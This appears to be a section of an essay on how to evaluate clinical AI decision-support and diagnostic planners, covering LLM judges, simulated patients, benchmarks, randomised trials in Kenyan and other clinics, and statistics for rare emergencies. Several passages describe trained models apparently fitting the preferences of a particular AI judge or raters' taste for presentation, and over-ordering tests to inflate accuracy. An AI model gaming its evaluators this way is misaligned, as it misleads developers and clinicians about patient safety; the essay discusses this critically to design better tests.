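Changing only the raters can still make a big difference. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that checks clinicians' notes for errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes an audit of the first version, in which Penda's quality team reviewed 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from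 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8%. If that were also the true rate in Penda's audit, the chance of finding none in its 99 usable cases would be about one in 3,000, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The reviewers may have applied different standards, or the cases may have differed.

In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a small Gemini model on interviews with simulated psychiatric patients. An LLM judge scored each interview against a clinical rubric. For testing, they changed the judge, the raters and the patients, and compared the trained agent with the same model before training, using identical prompts and tools.

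On 127 simulated cases, the judge Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the untrained model a reward of 0.294 and the trained one 0.564. GPT-5.6-Luna, a judge from a different company, gave them 0.278 and 0.443. Switching to the second judge barely changed the untrained model's score but lowered the trained model's by 0.12. Training may have partly fitted the agent to the preferences of Gemini-like judges, though a judge that generally gives fewer high scores would produce the same pattern.

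For 60 of the cases, psychiatrists also played the patients, and other psychiatrists scored the transcripts without knowing which model had conducted the interview. These raters preferred the trained agent in 46 pairs, and Gemini scored it higher in 55. Gemini and the raters agreed on 68% of pairs, slightly less than the 72% expected by chance, so Gemini's choice of winner carried no information about individual cases. Its scores did carry some, because the sizes of its score differences were moderately correlated with the raters' (0.40).

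Testing with simulated patients also underestimated the length of the trained agent's interviews. The agent took a median of 16 turns with simulated patients, compared with 60 when psychiatrists played the patients. The untrained model took 8 turns in both settings. A developer who tested only in the training simulator would have missed most of the extra time that patients would spend answering questions.

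### Exam questions, simulated patients and records

Exam questions are the easiest way to test a planner against known answers. According to *ClinEnv* (2026), the widely used MedQA set has 12,723 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A lower score after preference training would indicate that the planner had lost medical knowledge. Developers could infer little about planning from a higher score, because the planner doesn't have to ask for any information to answer exam questions.

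AgentClinic turns exam questions and hospital records into consultations in which the agent must question a simulated patient. ResidencyRL's trained agent did much better on the exam-style cases than on those from records. *ActiveMedAgent* (2026) describes SDBench, which turns difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters in which every test has a price.

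The prices matter because an agent can improve its accuracy by ordering more tests. *GraphDx* (2026) ran MAI-DxO, a system designed to choose tests step by step, on real hospital records. With DeepSeek-V3 as the underlying model, MAI-DxO ordered an average of $1,497 of tests per case, while the paper's own system ordered $340 and diagnosed more accurately. The comparison may favour the paper's own system, but measuring accuracy alone would have missed the difference in cost.

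MedAgentBench gives agents 300 tasks in a patient record system, such as reviewing charts and placing orders, and checks the state of the database afterwards. Scores are now close to the ceiling. In *Cura 1T* (2026), a fine-tuned model scored 94.0% and the best general-purpose model scored 93.7%. Before fine-tuning, the first model often chose the right action but entered it in a form that the system rejected. The benchmark therefore mostly measures whether an agent can carry out an order, rather than whether the order was wise.

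*HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder set of 75 tasks on raw medical data. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 57.3% and GPT-6 Astra 50.7%, a difference of five tasks, with one attempt per task. The tasks involve correcting X-ray reports, selecting tumour samples and finding errors in databases, but none requires the agent to manage a patient.

The closest match to the chest-pain planner is EDBench-CP, from *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026). It uses real emergency visits for chest pain, penalizes the agent for each piece of evidence and compares its diagnosis with the discharge diagnosis. However, it gives the agent the whole history in one block, so it can't detect when a planner fails to ask about back pain. The agent also doesn't treat patients or decide whether they can go home.

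Agents can do well at this kind of diagnosis. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), four systems matched the recorded diagnosis in 86% to 92% of runs on hospital admissions. But a record contains results only for the tests that doctors ordered. The benchmark in *Safe to Stop?* (2026), which covers 1,834 emergency visits for abdominal pain, returns "no recorded result" when an agent requests a missing test, and still charges for it. A planner that orders a CT scan for a patient whose doctors missed a torn aorta would therefore be charged for the scan but get no result. If the discharge diagnosis were also wrong, the planner would lose points for a correct diagnosis.

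A developer should also test the planner on data from hospitals that supplied no training cases. *CDPR* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a planner that had the best average accuracy across three datasets. On the hardest dataset, a private one from outside the training data, the planner diagnosed 30% of cases correctly, compared with 34% for a larger model that tended to order more tests.

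### Expert review and audits of the steps

Experts can supply an answer key if they judge the cases before anyone sees the AI's output. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, had three physicians label each of 2,000 messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The physicians found a hazard in 165 messages. No tool or combination of tools both caught 80% of the hazards and passed 80% of the harmless messages. The single tool with the best balance caught 59% of the hazards and passed 59% of the harmless messages.

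One workflow caught 94% of the hazards, but it flagged 878 of every 1,000 messages for review. Similarly, a planner could find nearly every torn aorta by scanning nearly everyone. Colloquial language appeared in 59% of the real messages, compared with 20% of the 41 test cases that physicians had written. A planner that recognises "tearing pain radiating to the back" may still miss a patient who describes the same pain in everyday words.

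Developers also need experts to judge plans that have no single right answer. They can make this review more informative than another win rate by showing the experts the confirmed diagnosis and asking whether each decision was reasonable given the information the planner had at the time.

Auditing a planner's steps can show that it reached a right answer by a bad route, such as a correct diagnosis after nine needless tests. In *DDX-TRACE* (2026), some models stopped before completing the work-up, while others kept requesting evidence without reaching better diagnoses. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study of 200 cases in which the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians' choices.

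A developer needs to measure both intermediate steps and final success, because better steps don't guarantee a better result. *MedHarnessBench* (2026) tested agents with support software designed for healthcare. With the software, GPT-5.4's score for intermediate steps on administrative tasks rose from 54% to 63%, but its final success rate fell from 27% to 11%. On a set of physicians' tasks, the intermediate score fell and final success rose.

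### Trials that measure care and outcomes

Baydili, Tasci and colleagues argue in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) that high accuracy on past cases does not establish that a system is useful in diagnosis. To find out whether it is, researchers have to observe what happens when clinicians and patients use it.

Korom and colleagues tested the second version of AI Consult, which runs in the background and interrupts clinicians only for serious concerns. They compared 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics, where about half of the clinicians used the tool. Independent physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. When GPT-4.1 rated the visits, the reductions were 19% and 22%. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due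 to chance.

In a later trial in the same network, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have less training than doctors, to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm. Patients and the staff who telephoned them didn't know the assignment, nor did the physicians who judged the reported events.

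| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Median patient satisfaction (1 to 5) | 4.0 | 4.0 |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics, with one clinic contributing 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the other. The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failures but could have missed a smaller benefit.

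Physicians who reviewed 2,000 of the visits saw a clearer improvement. The odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher with the tool. But clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so the notes may have improved more than the care did. The trial found no clear difference in antibiotic prescribing for fever or in the treatment of high blood pressure.

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested PreA, a chatbot that does more of a planner's work. It questions patients, suggests diagnoses and tests, and writes a report for the specialist. In a randomised trial with 2,069 participants, consultations lasted 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes when they hadn't used it. Specialists rated PreA's reports 3.69 out of 5 for helping to coordinate care, compared with 1.73 for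 the usual reports, but the usual reports were a weak comparison because they gave only the patient's age and sex. The specialists' notes on diagnosis, tests and treatment did not differ detectably between the groups, and the trial did not measure whether patients recovered.

None of these trials tested a planner fine-tuned on preferences between plans. AI Consult was GPT-4o with detailed instructions, and PreA was also a general model adapted through instructions. OpenAI trains such models partly on general preferences, but the trials didn't include a version without that training. AMIE comes closest, since its Dialogue Agent had preference training. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AMIE, but the trial compared care with and without the system, so it can't isolate the effect of the preference training.

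We therefore can't tell from the trials whether preference training helps or harms patients. The trials do show that experts can judge decisions to be better even when any benefit to patients is too small to detect in nearly 10,000 visits. Similar ratings for a preference-trained planner would be weak evidence that its patients recovered more often. Tao and colleagues also found that PreA did worse in simulation after further fine-tuning on local medical conversations. They warn that such data can contain diagnostic shortcuts, which is also a risk with local doctors' preferences.

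### How many dangerous cases a test needs

An average over ordinary patients says little about rare emergencies. Murphy and Saenz's pain test, for instance, had only two high-risk patients. Suppose a planner handles all $n$ dangerous cases correctly. The lowest success rate still compatible with that result, at one-sided 95% confidence, is the $p$ for which $p^n = 0.05$:

$$p_{\text{lower}} = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

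If the planner is correct in two out of two cases, its failure rate on such cases could still be as high as 78%, at 95% confidence. If it is correct in all $n$ cases, for larger $n$, this upper bound is approximately $3/n$.

| Cases without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 98 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The row for 98 applies to a study of Google's medical chatbot. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. The true rate of such stops could still be as high as 3%, and most of the patients probably did not have emergencies.

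To show that a planner's failure rate is below 1%, a developer needs to test it on about 300 dangerous cases if it never fails, or about 470 if it fails once. A planner with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without a failure, so a developer who expects occasional failures should plan a larger test.

Running a planner more times on the same patients is no substitute for testing it on more patients. Ten runs on each of 30 patients give 300 results, but a planner that gets a case wrong once tends to get it wrong every time. If the correlation between results for the same patient is 0.8, the 300 runs contain about as much information as one run on each of 37 patients.

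Finding enough patients is the hard part. In the Swedish study of aortic emergencies, about 19 of 98 patients had an ECG that suggested a heart attack, based on the reported percentages. Those 98 patients came from two years of emergency visits in southern Sweden, so collecting 300 with a misleading ECG would require pooling hospital records from about 16 such regions over the same length of time.

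A test set with so many emergencies also makes the planner look more useful than it would be in practice. Suppose the planner orders scans for 95% of patients with a torn aorta and 10% of the others. In a test set split evenly between the two groups, about 90% of the scans would find a tear. In a hospital where one patient in a hundred has a tear, only about 9% would. Developers should therefore report the two scan rates separately and recalculate the totals for the real mix of patients.

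### A test for the chest-pain planner

The planner's developers could begin with the SFT model and compare four versions of it on the same cases:

- the model before preference training
- the model after DPO on pairs that doctors labelled without knowing the diagnosis
- the model after DPO on the same pairs, relabelled by doctors who know the diagnosis
- the model after further SFT on the plans that the first group of doctors chose

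Comparing the first two versions measures the effect of preference training. If relabelling the pairs helps, the original labels were part of the problem. If SFT on the chosen plans does as well as DPO, the planner gained from seeing good examples, and contrasting them with rejected plans added little. Results vary by chance between training runs, so the developers should train each of the last three versions several times.

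The test cases should come from hospitals that supplied no training data, and the diagnosis should rest on a scan, an operation, an autopsy or long enough follow-up. A simulated patient answers the planner's questions from the record, in ordinary language. When the planner orders a scan that the hospital never did, the simulator returns a result that fits the confirmed diagnosis. Four groups need separate results:

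- at least 300 patients with a torn aorta and an ECG that suggests a heart attack
- 300 with a torn aorta and no such ECG
- 300 with a heart attack, for whom an unnecessary scan delays treatment
- 1,000 consecutive patients with neither condition

If the hospitals can't find enough patients for the first group, doctors could write additional cases, with separate results for real and invented patients.

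The developers should also change irrelevant details and check whether the plan changes. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes a study in which one stigmatising detail in the record moved some high-risk patients down the queue.

The main measure is the share of torn aortas that the planner finds before it recommends treatment for a heart attack, which a program can read from the log. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) lists premature diagnosis and missed rare conditions among the main risks for a chest-pain agent, so the log should also show whether the planner kept investigating after an ECG that seemed to settle the diagnosis. The measures of burden are the scans given to patients without a tear, the number of other tests and questions, and the delay in treating heart attacks.

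Doctors similar to those who labelled the training pairs then compare plans from before and after DPO, first as written and then after an editor has put both into the same format without changing any decisions. If the fine-tuned planner's advantage disappears in the second comparison, the doctors preferred how its plans were presented.

With invented numbers, the results could look like this:

| | Before DPO | Learned the goal | Learned rater taste | Learned both |
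|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters prefer the plans after DPO | – | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Same, with plans in one format | – | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Torn aortas found | 60% | 75% | 60% | 75% |
| Patients without a tear who get a scan | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Some of the raters' preferences concern content, such as a preference for fewer tests, and would remain after the change of format. They would show up as a high win rate with no increase in the tears found. Results for each of the four patient groups can also reveal a mixture that the overall figures hide. If the planner spares ordinary patients needless tests but misses more tears in patients with a misleading ECG, it has learned the goal for common cases and the raters' mistake for rare ones.

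The planner could also find more tears by ordering more scans. Suppose that after DPO it scans 28% of patients without a tear, up from 10%. Scanning a random fifth of the patients whom the earlier planner left unscanned would produce the same increase and raise the share of tears found from 60% to 68%. The planner would have to find more than 68% of tears to show that it had become better at choosing whom to scan.

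Because both versions handle the same patients, the developers can count the cases where the result changed. Suppose 300 patients have a misleading ECG, and among them the planner after DPO misses 30 tears it used to find and finds 15 it used to miss. If training had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The result would be fairly good evidence of harm, even if raters preferred the new plans in every group.

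A planner that passes could next run silently in an emergency department, making recommendations that the doctors don't see. This would test it on consecutive real patients without exposing them to its mistakes. A randomised trial could then measure how long it takes to diagnose a torn aorta. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) notes that mortality matters more to patients but has many causes besides the tool. A change in time to diagnosis is easier to attribute to the planner, and a trial could detect it with far fewer patients.
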